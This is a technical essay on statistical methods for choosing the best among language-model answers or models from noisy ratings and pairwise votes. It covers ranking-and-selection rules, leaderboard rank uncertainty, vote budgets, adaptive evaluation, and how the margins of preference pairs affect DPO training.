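Li and colleagues also fix the size of the set when they use a language model to screen laptop designs, and they count the set as good if its members are close to the true top designs. They estimate that about $62 of calls to GPT-4o mini could be enough to screen all 3,240 designs. Asking a model to name the best designs directly often failed to give meaningful results, even when there were few designs.

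Screening can also be the first of two steps. Kim and Nelson describe a procedure that splits the 5% risk of error equally between a Gupta-style screening round and a Bechhofer-style final round. They used it to look for the cheapest of five inventory policies. The screening round eliminated three policies after ten simulation runs of each. The other two needed 209 and 349 runs in total before the procedure picked the right one.

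Two of the inventory policies were much cheaper than the rest, which made the screening easy. Good answers from one model are harder to screen. Suppose 16 answers have true qualities with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each gets ten ratings with a σ of 1. By a rough calculation, a first round that uses half of the 5% risk would take 160 ratings and drop only about five answers on average.

### Choosing from the kept set

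The simplest choice is the answer with the highest average. Picking at random from the three kept answers gives each an equal chance but is slightly worse for the user. If the averages are accurate, about 55% of judges would prefer the top answer to a random pick. Picking at random may still be worthwhile if thousands of people ask the same question and the developer doesn't want them all to get the same reply.

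According to Eckman and colleagues, having several candidates left also lets the decision-maker consider things the ratings did not measure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Cornell University's simulation team identified the six testing policies that best limited infections among residents, then recommended the most efficient of them in terms of testing frequency. For model answers, the second criterion could be length, the cost of producing the answer, or safety.

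A developer can also keep all three answers in the set. A user who asks for a birthday poem might like to see all three. In training, the developer could label the kept answer as better in the three pairs that include the dropped answer, and record the other three pairs as ties. The first three labels are fairly safe because the dropped answer trails each of the others by at least 0.8, which is 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

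### Whether a second criterion brings back the close calls

Three answers that are too close to separate on quality may also be too close to separate on safety. This depends on how the developer measures the second criterion. Counting words identifies the shortest answer with certainty, but safety usually requires judges, whose ratings are as noisy as the quality ratings. Judges can also miss a rare flaw entirely. If one reader in 20 would notice a dangerous detail, there is a 28% chance that none of 25 readers will. This is another reason to check for disqualifying flaws before the quality ratings start.

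When two answers have passed such a check and the ratings are precise enough to show that they are close in both quality and safety, the chooser loses little of either by picking one at random.

A more serious problem is that the second criterion has more influence when the data is poor. Fewer ratings produce a larger set, so a developer who always picks the shortest answer in the set could get shorter answers by collecting fewer ratings. In the example, the shortest answer might be the one with an average rating of 7.9, which could be 0.88 worse than the best.

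To prevent this, the developer can apply the second criterion only to answers whose largest plausible shortfall is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 and 25 ratings each, only the leader qualifies. Collecting more ratings gives the developer more freedom to choose. With 100 ratings each and the same averages, the answer at 8.0 would also qualify, because its largest plausible shortfall would be 0.49.

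In training, the policy would also learn the second criterion, which is fine if the developer wants shorter answers. A random choice would avoid pushing the policy toward shorter or longer answers.

### Rank intervals for models

The closest uses in AI compare whole models. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* gives each model a range of possible ranks. It tests every pair of models in both directions and counts the clear results. If three of 15 models are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, its rank is between 4 and 10. The models whose range includes first place correspond to Gupta's kept set.

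The study applied this to 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When it treated all 570,000 results per model as separate pieces of evidence, every model got its own rank. The ranges overlapped when the study used its indifference margin, under which a model counted as better only if the evidence showed a lead of more than 2 percentage points.

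They also overlapped without any margin when the study treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, and three models could then each have been fourth. A lead on these questions may not carry over to a new subject, however many wordings of each question the researchers try. Gupta's rule needs the same caution because it assumes independent ratings. If five people supply all 25 ratings of each answer, the allowed shortfall of 0.58 may be much too small.

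### Shared ranks and fragile leads

Chatbot Arena has long published a ranking in which several models can share first place. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence interval lies entirely above its own. This rule is more cautious than Gupta's when there are few candidates. If all the scores have equal and independent errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, whereas Gupta's *d* is 2.92 for four candidates and 3.72 for 20.

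Rankings without ties can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. The refitting confirms every change they report, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also change the leader.

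Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, a leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated both votes as atypical of user preferences.

These were the two most damaging votes to remove, and removing votes at random has much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The finding shows that the leader's advantage was tiny, not that the ranking changes from day to day. A method that keeps every candidate that may be the best would have reported the top two as undecided.

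The leader was more secure on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions. Changing first place there required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and careful questions explain the difference. But when a language model was the judge, it still took removing 1.7% of votes, so expert judges can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings are harder to change when the scores are further apart.

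When models could share first place, it took 29 removed votes instead of two to change which models were at the top of Chatbot Arena. On Search Arena, sharing first place made the top group easier to change, and the number fell from 61 to 25. A shared first place still has a cut-off, and a small change in the data can move a model from just below it into the group. On both leaderboards, the change Huang and colleagues found was a new model joining the group. This matters to a company that advertises its model as the sole leader, but someone choosing from the group can still pick any of the earlier leaders.

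## How many comparisons are needed

Bechhofer's and Gupta's formulas apply to ratings, but developers mostly collect votes. With two answers, the chooser takes the one with more votes, and the number of votes needed depends on how likely a judge is to prefer the better answer. The vote counts below are calculations, not experimental results.

### Choosing takes fewer votes than proving

Let *p* be the better answer's win probability. After *n* votes, its share of the vote has a standard error of about 0.5/√n if *p* is not far from 50%. The chooser goes wrong when that share falls below one half. For this to happen only 5% of the time, *p* has to be 1.645 standard errors above one half, which gives:

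n = (1.645 · 0.5)² / (p − 0.5)² ≈ 0.68 / (p − 0.5)²

Proving that one answer is better takes more votes. In a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, that answer's share of the votes must exceed 50% by at least 1.645 standard errors. An 80% chance of passing the test requires about 1.55 / (p − 0.5)² votes. The table compares the two requirements, and its last column shows the effect of discarding ties when a fifth of votes are ties.

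| Better answer's win probability | Votes to choose it 95% of the time | Votes to prove it is better | Votes to choose, if a fifth are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17 | 39 | 22 |
| 60% | 68 | 155 | 85 |
| 55% | 271 | 618 | 339 |
| 52% | 1,691 | 3,864 | 2,114 |

The significance test requires more votes because it limits the chance of declaring a winner when the answers are equally good. Someone who only has to pick an answer doesn't need that protection, since either of two equal answers will do. With 68 votes and a 60% chance that each vote favors the better answer, the majority picks the better answer 95% of the time, but the result is significant only about half the time. A developer who discarded every pair without a significant result would therefore lose about half of these pairs.

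Accepting more risk or stopping early also reduces the number of votes needed. If the better answer has a 60% chance of winning each vote, 18 votes are enough to choose it 80% of the time. Someone who has planned 67 votes can stop as soon as one answer has 34, because the other can no longer catch up. At the same win probability, this takes about 57 votes on average.

Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer leads to the same choice as discarding it. Forbidding ties increases the number of votes needed if judges who see no difference then guess. Suppose a fifth of judges see no difference and the rest prefer the better answer 60% of the time. Forced guesses reduce that share to 58%, and the chooser needs 106 votes instead of 85. *Ranking and Selection in the Method of Paired Comparison* (Scariah, 1983) also found that allowing ties raised the probability of correct selection when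 judges compared several candidates.

### Several candidates

The simplest design for more than two candidates is a round robin, in which judges vote *n* times on every pair and the candidate with the most wins is chosen. Trawinski and David worked out selection rules for this design in 1963. According to Scariah, they tabulated the necessary *n* for 2 to 20 candidates and win probabilities from 55% to 95%. They also adapted Gupta's rule to keep every candidate whose number of wins is close enough to the leader's.

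If the best of *k* candidates beats each of the others with probability *p*, and the others are equally good, a normal approximation gives the votes per pair:

n = d² / (4k · (p − 0.5)²)

Here *d* is the constant from Bechhofer's formula. For four answers, a *p* of 60% and 95% confidence, this comes to 54 votes on each of six pairs, or 324 in total. With ten answers, each answer takes part in nine pairs, so 30 votes per pair are enough, but there are 45 pairs, which brings the total to 1,350 votes.

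Trawinski and David showed by example that the case where the other answers are equal is not always the hardest, and they could not find the one that is. Suppose two of the ten answers are good, the better one beats the other 60% of the time, and both always beat the remaining eight. Only the 30 votes between the two good answers can separate them, so the chooser finds the better one about 86% of the time instead of 95%.

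Most votes in a round robin go to pairs that don't include the best answer. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a 1959 study of tournaments, noted that such a balanced design may use more comparisons than necessary when the goal is only to find the best, and examined knock-out tournaments as an alternative. If the best of 16 answers beats each rival 60% of the time, a round robin takes about 2,500 votes. A knock-out has only 15 matches, so at 125 votes each it takes 1,875. With four answers the saving is smaller, since a knock-out takes 288 votes and a round robin takes 324.

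### An elimination procedure, step by step

Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, turned the knock-out into a procedure that guarantees a good selection. The chooser sets a tolerance ε (epsilon), measured in win probability, and an accepted risk α of a bad selection. With ε = 0.1, an answer is good enough if it would win at least 40% of votes against the best. The procedure, called Knockout, then works as follows:

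1. Pair the remaining answers at random.
2. Collect votes on each pair until one answer is clearly ahead or the votes reach a cap.
3. Keep the answer with more votes from each pair, tossing a coin if they are level.
4. Repeat with the winners until one answer remains.

In round *i*, the tolerance is εᵢ = 0.26 · ε / 2^(i/3) and the risk is αᵢ = α / 2^i. However many rounds there are, the tolerances add up to no more than ε and the risks to no more than α. The cap on votes for one pair is:

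m = ln(2/αᵢ) / (2εᵢ²)

After *r* votes, an answer is clearly ahead if its share of them exceeds one half by more than √(ln(4r²/αᵢ) / (2r)) − εᵢ. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, voting on a first-round pair that splits 90 to 10 would stop after about 35 votes, and on one that splits 60 to 40 after about 620. Two equal answers would normally use all 5,150 votes the cap allows. Falahatgar and colleagues point out that some older methods, which assume a minimum gap between candidates, never stop if two candidates are exactly equal.

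The guarantee holds because only one match per round, the one that includes the best remaining answer, can substantially reduce the quality of the best answer that survives. If the opponent in that match is worse by more than εᵢ, the better answer wins with probability at least 1 − αᵢ. If the opponent is closer than that, a loss reduces the quality by at most εᵢ. The risk in a round therefore doesn't grow with the number of pairs, and the total number of votes grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. No procedure with this guarantee can improve on that total by more than a constant factor.

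That constant is large. For four answers, the caps allow nearly 20,000 votes, mostly because the schedule has to work for any number of rounds. With only two rounds, a chooser could set a tolerance of 0.05 and a risk of 2.5% for each round and take a plain majority. That gives the same guarantee with 385 votes per match, or 1,155 in all.

Knockout also assumes that judges' preferences meet two conditions. If judges prefer A to B and B to C, then A's lead over C must be at least as large as the larger of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, and no larger than the sum of the two. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, but the preferences of judges with opposed tastes may not. Falahatgar and colleagues report that without any such conditions, the number of comparisons has to grow with the square of the number of candidates.

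A developer who wants to keep several answers can use a similar tournament. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) describes one. To keep three answers, it would split the field into groups of about six and keep three from each group in every round. Dueling bandit methods suit services that collect votes from live users, because they are designed both to find a winner and to limit the total loss from showing weaker candidates while the votes come in.

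### Spending votes on the close contenders

Elimination is one way to adapt a budget to early results. Another is optimal computing budget allocation, which engineers developed in the 1990s to divide a fixed number of simulation runs among competing designs. It gives each rival of the best candidate a number of measurements proportional to (σ/*g*)², where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement and *g* is the rival's gap to the best.

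If three answers trail the best by 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on a rating scale where σ is 1, their shares of the ratings are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. Out of 375 ratings, the closest rival gets 160, the other two get 40 and 10, and the best answer gets 165. The chance of picking the wrong answer is about 1.5%, compared with 4.4% if all four share the ratings equally. Nobody knows the gaps in advance, so the chooser starts with a few ratings of each answer and updates the shares as more arrive.

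Xiao, Zhang and colleagues adapt this method to votes in *Ranking and selection for pairwise comparison*. They score each candidate by its expected results against all the others, so a vote on one pair improves the estimates for both candidates. Their rule directs votes to the candidates hardest to place above or below the midpoint between the top two scores. The rule doesn't require that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C.

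Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name best-arm identification. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues used it in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) to find the best of 100 to 200 models or prompts on existing benchmarks. One of their algorithms adds a bonus to each model's average score, and the bonus shrinks as the model answers more questions. The model with the highest total answers the next question. Weak models soon stop receiving questions, and the researchers found the best model with 5–15% of the usual evaluations.

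The difficulty of the search depends on the sum of 1/gap² over all the rivals. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and a contestant, this sum was 966. Removing GPT-4 Turbo from the contestants raised it to 4,462, because the new leader was much closer to its rivals. The sum also rises when a model's best answers become more alike.

Later methods need even less evaluation. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) predicts unmeasured scores and corrects for prediction errors. Its method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than the simpler algorithm to find the best model 95% of the time. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) prioritises annotating questions on which the models most likely to be best give different answers.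 This cut annotation by up to 81.8% compared with the strongest alternative.

### A test on translation systems

Zouhar and colleagues tested adaptive allocation on 290,000 human scores from 37 translation contests held between 2023 and 2025, with an average of 15 systems and 570 texts per contest. Because people had already scored every system on every text, the researchers could replay each contest with fewer scores and compare the resulting ranking with the ranking from all the scores.

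Every system began with scores on five texts. The best-performing method then chose at random which system to score next, weighting each one by one divided by its current rank, so the leader was three times as likely to be chosen as the system in third place. Success was measured by agreement with the full ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect and errors near the top count most.

Averaged over all budgets, agreement rose from 0.924 with equal effort to 0.951. The share of system pairs in the wrong order, weighted in the same way, fell from 3.8% to about 2.5%. An idealised method that could look up the full results before each step also reached only 0.951. These figures compare accuracy at the same budget, so they don't translate directly into a percentage of effort saved.

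The improvement made the lower ranks less accurate. When all errors counted equally, agreement fell from 0.892 to 0.885. Zouhar and colleagues also warn that judges may become stricter as they see more good translations, which can't be tested by replaying old scores. The organisers of the 2026 contest have since used adaptive allocation live.

These methods rank systems or models, so each new prompt adds evidence about a model's average quality. Votes on other prompts are not direct evidence about which of two particular explanations of the sky is better, though they can train a reward model to predict it. With only two answers, every vote compares the same pair, so the chooser can adapt only by deciding when to stop collecting votes.

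### More votes on each pair, or more pairs

Anyone ranking two models has to decide whether to collect several votes on each prompt or to use more prompts. Zouhar and colleagues prove that a new item is more informative than a repeated one, because repeated scores share whatever is unusual about the item. For votes, let *v* be the variance of the win probability across prompts and *w* the remaining variance of a single vote. With *B* votes in total and *m* votes per prompt:

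standard error of the overall win probability = √((m · v + w) / B)

Suppose two models are about equal overall, but the win probability varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then *v* is 0.04 and *w* is 0.21. A thousand votes on separate prompts give a standard error of 1.6 points. Ten votes on each of 100 prompts give 2.5 points, the same as 410 votes on separate prompts.

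Collecting several votes on the same prompt makes sense when new prompts are expensive. The best number of votes per prompt is √((c/b) · (w/v)), where *c* is the cost of a new prompt with its two answers, *b* is the cost of a vote, *w* is the variance among votes on the same prompt, and *v* is the variance between prompts. If the two costs are equal, the formula gives about two votes per prompt. For chat models, a new prompt usually costs far less than a human vote, so one vote per prompt is best.

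For training data, a similar calculation favours labelling new pairs over collecting more votes on the same ones. Suppose judges pick the better answer 60% of the time, and a developer can collect 30,000 votes. With one vote per pair, the developer can label 30,000 pairs, 60% of them correctly. With three votes per pair, the developer can label only 10,000, and the majority is right 64.8% of the time. To learn a simple preference shared by all the pairs, a reward model has to detect that correct labels outnumber wrong ones. Correct labels lead by 20 percentage points in the larger set, or about 35 standard errors, and by 29.6 points in the smaller set, or about 30 standard errors.

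If the developer keeps all three votes instead of just the majority, the smaller set gives as strong a signal as the larger one, but it covers only a third as many pairs. Repeated votes are more useful for a test set, where a wrong label makes a good reward model look bad. They also help developers who want to label evenly split pairs as ties.

### Biases that judges share

All these formulas assume that judges' errors are independent. Suppose instead that judges like long answers so much that the better but shorter answer wins only 45% of votes. Collecting more votes then makes the chooser more certain of the worse answer, which the majority picks 84% of the time with 100 votes and 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

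Usually the chooser doesn't know which way the bias runs. If shared leanings typically shift the win probability on a pair by 5 percentage points in either direction, the error in the measured win probability is:

√(0.05² + 0.25/n)

The standard error of the measured win rate, including bias, is 7.1 percentage points after 100 votes and 5.2 after 1,000, and it never falls below 5. If an answer's unbiased win probability is 55%, the 271 votes in the first table would yield the right choice 80% of the time, and unlimited votes would raise this to 84%.

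Asking one language model to judge the same pair 100 times doesn't reduce its bias, because every repetition has the same bias. Showing the answers in both orders removes a bias toward the first answer, but not one toward longer answers. Adding different kinds of judges helps to the extent that their biases differ. Four equally weighted groups of judges with independent 5-point biases would reduce the error that remains after many comparisons from 5 points to 2.5.

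In a ranking of models, votes on many prompts average out biases that vary from prompt to prompt, but they don't remove a bias towards long answers if one model always writes more.

### When to stop voting

A 95% target ignores what a mistake costs. The expected shortfall from the best candidate, which Eckman and Henderson call the expected opportunity cost, takes this into account and leads to a simple stopping rule:

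Stop when the next batch of votes would cost more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

To apply the rule to two answers, the chooser needs an estimate *M* of the leader's advantage on the Bradley–Terry scale and the standard deviation *s* of the remaining uncertainty. If that uncertainty is roughly normal, the expected loss from choosing the leader now is:

L = s · (φ(z) − z · Φ(−z)), where z = M/s

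As before, φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. More voting can improve the choice by at most *L*, so if *L* is worth less than the price of one vote, the chooser can stop without calculating anything else.

Sometimes the right number of comparisons is zero. Suppose someone asks for a birthday poem and the model writes two. Gaps between this model's poems have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reader would value a gap of 1 at 10 cents. Before any votes, *M* is 0 and *s* is 0.5, so *L* is 0.2, worth 2 cents. If a human vote costs 50 cents, the service should pick a poem at random. A model's vote at 1 cent would also cost more than it is worth, because a single vote reduces the expected loss by only about 0.06, or 0.6 cents. A model's vote at a tenth of a cent would be worth buying.

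The same rule can determine whether to buy another 100 votes on the two explanations of the sky. Under the same assumption about gaps, the 52 to 48 split gives *M* = 0.07 and *s* = 0.19, so *L* is about 0.045. For a single reader, that is worth less than half a cent, so voting should stop.

If 100,000 readers will see the chosen explanation, the expected loss is about $450. Another 100 votes would typically move the estimated lead by 0.13. Putting 0.13 in place of *s* in the formula gives an expected saving of 0.023, or about $230. The votes cost $50, so they are worth buying if the judges don't share a bias. Someone planning a single round of votes from scratch for these readers should buy about 170, a tenth of the number needed to find a 52% favourite with 95% confidence.

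The normal curve leaves out rare disasters. If there is a 1% chance that one of two answers contains an error that would cost the reader $200, choosing at random has an expected cost of $1 from that risk. Paying 50 cents to check both answers reliably would then be worthwhile, even for a single reader.

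## Which comparisons carry the most information

A developer with a fixed number of votes can choose which pairs of answers to compare. Which pairs are most informative depends on what the developer wants to learn. By one standard measure, a vote reveals the most about the size of the gap in quality when the two answers are equally good. By another, a vote between equally good answers reveals nothing about which is better.

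### The size of a gap and its direction

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. For the gap between two answers in the Bradley–Terry model, one vote contributes:

information about the size = p(1 − p)

Each vote between two answers provides p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between them, where *p* is the probability that the better answer wins. This is highest, at 0.25, when judges split evenly, and it falls as the result becomes easier to predict. After *n* votes, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

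For the direction, suppose a chooser knows that one answer leads by *g* but not which one. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is the leader by e^g, and each vote for B divides them by e^g. On average, a vote moves the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by an amount called the expected log-likelihood ratio:

evidence about the direction = (2p − 1) · g

| Gap | Information about the size | Evidence about the direction | Standard error of the gap after 100 votes |
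|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.52 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.86 | 0.75 |

Widening the gap between two answers from 0.2 to 2 cuts the information about the size of the gap by more than half, but it multiplies the evidence about which answer is better by roughly 76. To be 95% sure which answer is better when the gap is 0.2, a chooser needs one answer to lead by 15 votes, which takes 136 votes on average. When the gap is 2, a lead of two votes is enough, which takes two or three votes on average.

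The last column of the table shows why there is no contradiction. A hundred votes measure the smaller gap more precisely, but the error of 0.20 is as large as the gap, so it remains unclear which answer is better. The larger gap's error of 0.31 is far too small to reverse the order.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives both pieces of advice. It first shows that dividing a small error in a predicted win probability p by p(1 − p) gives the resulting error in the gap, and so recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in quality. An error of one percentage point shifts the gap by 0.04 if judges split evenly, but by 0.57 if the true gap is 4. The paper later recommends comparing answers that are further apart, because judges label those pairs correctly more often.

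The right measure depends on how the developer will use the scores. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the answers, so Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model that ranks them correctly would work just as well even if the gaps between its scores were wrong. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps, because the odds that a fully trained policy gives one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in reward.

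The measure of direction also assumes that nobody knows the better answer in advance. A vote between a good explanation of the sky and a page of gibberish would score very high on it, even though everyone would already know which was better.

### What one vote teaches a reward model

Each vote used to train a reward model adjusts parameters that affect the scores of all answers to all prompts. The value of a vote therefore depends on what it reveals about those shared parameters, and training doesn't require knowing the exact gap between any two answers.

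Suppose the only unknown is how much judges value vividness, and two explanations differ only in how vivid they are. The vote provides little information about that value if they hardly differ, because it is nearly a coin toss, or if they differ enormously, because the result is easy to predict. The information about the unknown weight, relative to the weight's size, is g² · p(1 − p), where g is the gap between the explanations and p is the probability that the better one wins. It is 0.01 at a gap of 0.2, 0.42 at a gap of 2, and 0.28 at a gap of 4. It peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of votes. One pair with a gap of 2 provides about as much information as 42 pairs with a gap of 0.2.

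When several weights are unknown, comparing two equally good answers can also be informative, provided they are good in different ways. If one explanation is much more vivid and the other much shorter, an even vote shows how judges weigh vividness against brevity, whereas an even vote on two near-copies shows almost nothing about the weights.

Active labelling turns this into a rule for choosing the next pair. The developer scores many unlabelled pairs with the current reward model and sends judges the pairs with the highest value of:

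value of a vote = p(1 − p) · V

where *V* is the variance of the reward model's predicted gap, a measure of how unsure its parameters leave it about this pair. The rule comes from the statistical theory of experimental design, where it is known as D-optimal design. For a reward model with a linear final layer, *V* follows from the features of the two answers and of all the pairs that judges have already labelled.

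A vote between two near-copies with a predicted win probability of 50% and a variance of 0.01 has a value of 0.0025. A vote between two very different answers with a predicted win probability of 73% and a variance of 1 has a value of 0.197, about 79 times as much. The developer has to update *V* after each choice, or the rule will keep selecting pairs that all provide the same information.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, credit Muldrew and colleagues (2024) and Shen and colleagues (2025) with introducing active learning for preference data. The Fisher-information rule is weak for this purpose because it treats every vote as an independent draw from a Bradley–Terry model. Pairs that divide judges by taste also have win probabilities near 50%, so the rule may use many votes on them without finding an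 answer that suits everyone.

### Training on wide and narrow margins

In most training experiments, pairs with wide margins work better than pairs with narrow ones, but the widest are not always the best. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had each of four Llama and Mistral models write 200 answers per prompt, and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then used DPO to train a separate policy on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair.

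They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this rate was 48.2% when the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was two below, about 3 percentage points higher than with the usual choice of the best and worst answers. It was only 34.6% when the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above.

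Training loss fell lowest on the best-versus-worst pairs, which suggests that the policy overfitted to an easy distinction. The lowest of 200 scores may also belong to an unusual failure, such as an answer that breaks off halfway, and the policy would learn little from it about ordinary weaknesses. For everyday use, Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the sampled answers with the worst of five random ones. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, although with normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 below. The rejected answer's exact position probably matters less than avoiding the extreme.

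Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with rated answers from many models. They split the pairs into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell steadily from the group with the largest rating differences to the group with the smallest.

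One possible reason is that DPO rewards only the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so the loss can fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls more. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is more likely when the two answers are nearly the same. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO on the wide pairs, starting with the widest, and then supervised fine-tuning on the narrow ones, which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one.

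With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO alone, and it also did better than discarding the narrow pairs. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, MixDPO scored about four to five points below DPO. The gain also depended on imitating only the narrowest tenth or so of the pairs. When imitation covered about half of them, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training.

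These results do not show that a vote between two close answers is informative. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred answer, so a close pair may help only because it contains a good text to imitate. A separate run that imitates the rejected answers would show whether the rater's choice mattered.

A third experiment varied the minimum margin directly. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in three rounds. In each round the model wrote several answers per prompt, and GPT-4o rated these answers and one of its own from 0 to 6. The researchers then paired answers whose ratings differed by at least the chosen margin and trained the model on those pairs with DPO.

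| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average rating, preferred / rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 | 38.1% |

The number of pairs fell by a factor of 82, while the win rate moved by at most 2.4 points and in no clear direction. At 32 pairs per training step, 1,815 pairs last fewer than 60 steps. The sweep did not include a run on 1,815 randomly chosen pairs, so these results don't establish that one wide pair is as useful as dozens of narrow ones.

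In another part of their 2024 study, Tsai and colleagues kept the margin rule fixed and varied the number of answers per prompt. The win rate was 44.9% with 6,733 pairs and 43.9% with 68,524, so most of the pairs may have been redundant whatever their margins. The researchers ran each setting only once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

### A small margin is not always a small gap

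All these margins come from language models or reward models, which make mistakes. Suppose the true gaps between the two answers in each pair have a standard deviation of 1, and so do the scorer's errors. About one in six pairs with a measured margin of zero would then have a true gap of more than 1. The scorer ranks the worse answer higher in 36% of pairs with a measured margin of 0.5, but in only 2% of pairs with a margin of 3. Selecting pairs with wide margins therefore removes wrong labels as well as small gaps, and either could explain the better training results.

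*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the margin between two answers depends on the scorer. It measured margins on UltraFeedback in two ways. One used scores from Skywork, an outside reward model, and the other used the change in each answer's probability after a small language model was trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs. The two margins were only weakly correlated. Even pairs with a wide margin under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another of similar accuracy.

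They also compared selection rules using the same number of pairs for each, which removes the difference in data volume that complicates the sweep by Tsai and colleagues. The table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for Llama-3.2-3B after DPO on 2,000 pairs from three datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's dialogues, and UltraFeedback.

| Selection of the 2,000 pairs | Summaries | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
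|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Widest margins, Skywork | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Margins near zero, Skywork | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Widest margins, small DPO model | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Margins near zero, small DPO model | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| All pairs in the dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with wide margins usually beat pairs with margins near zero, so the advantage doesn't come only from data volume. But each scorer's widest margins did worse than random pairs on one dataset, slightly worse for Skywork on the dialogues and much worse for the small DPO model on the summaries. A rule that favoured pairs only if both scorers gave them wide margins reached 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7%. Requiring agreement filters out many of the errors that only one scorer makes, so this result fits the view that noise is a large part of the problem with narrow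 margins.

Training on pairs where a scorer clearly preferred the rejected answer was harmful. With Skywork as the scorer, training on 2,000 such UltraFeedback pairs cut the win rate to 25.8%. Training loss fell as fast on these pairs as on those with wide positive margins, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the problem. An active-labelling rule that ranks pairs by absolute margin would select both kinds.

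Deng and colleagues explain the effect of noise as shrinkage. If errors reverse 20% of the labels, a true gap of 2 looks like a gap of about 1, and a model fitted to the labels learns weights that are too small. Selecting pairs with wide margins has the opposite effect, because it favours pairs whose scoring errors exaggerate the gap. In the example above, pairs with a measured margin of 3 have an average true gap of only 1.5. The two errors may partly cancel, but they are not guaranteed to balance.

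Margin filters also change the quality of the answers. In the sweep by Tsai and colleagues, the average rating of preferred answers hardly changed, while that of rejected answers fell from 3.70 to 0.92. In the narrow pair tested by Xiao and colleagues, the rejected answer was better than average, so training pushed down a good answer. A low win rate after training on such pairs may come from the quality of the rejected answer rather than the narrow gap.

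A cleaner experiment would start with pairs that have small measured margins and collect enough votes on each to separate the evenly matched pairs from those with a clear winner. Training on equal numbers of both kinds, matched for the quality of the preferred answers, would show whether small-margin pairs are uninformative or whether scorers just label them badly.

### The same pair can help one model and not another

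*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* more systematically varied the quality of answers and the gap between preferred and rejected ones. It built 21 datasets by pairing answers from seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always preferring the larger model's answer. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, improved more when trained on datasets with a larger average rating gap between preferred and rejected answers, up to a gap of about 0.55 points. Wider gaps brought no further gain.

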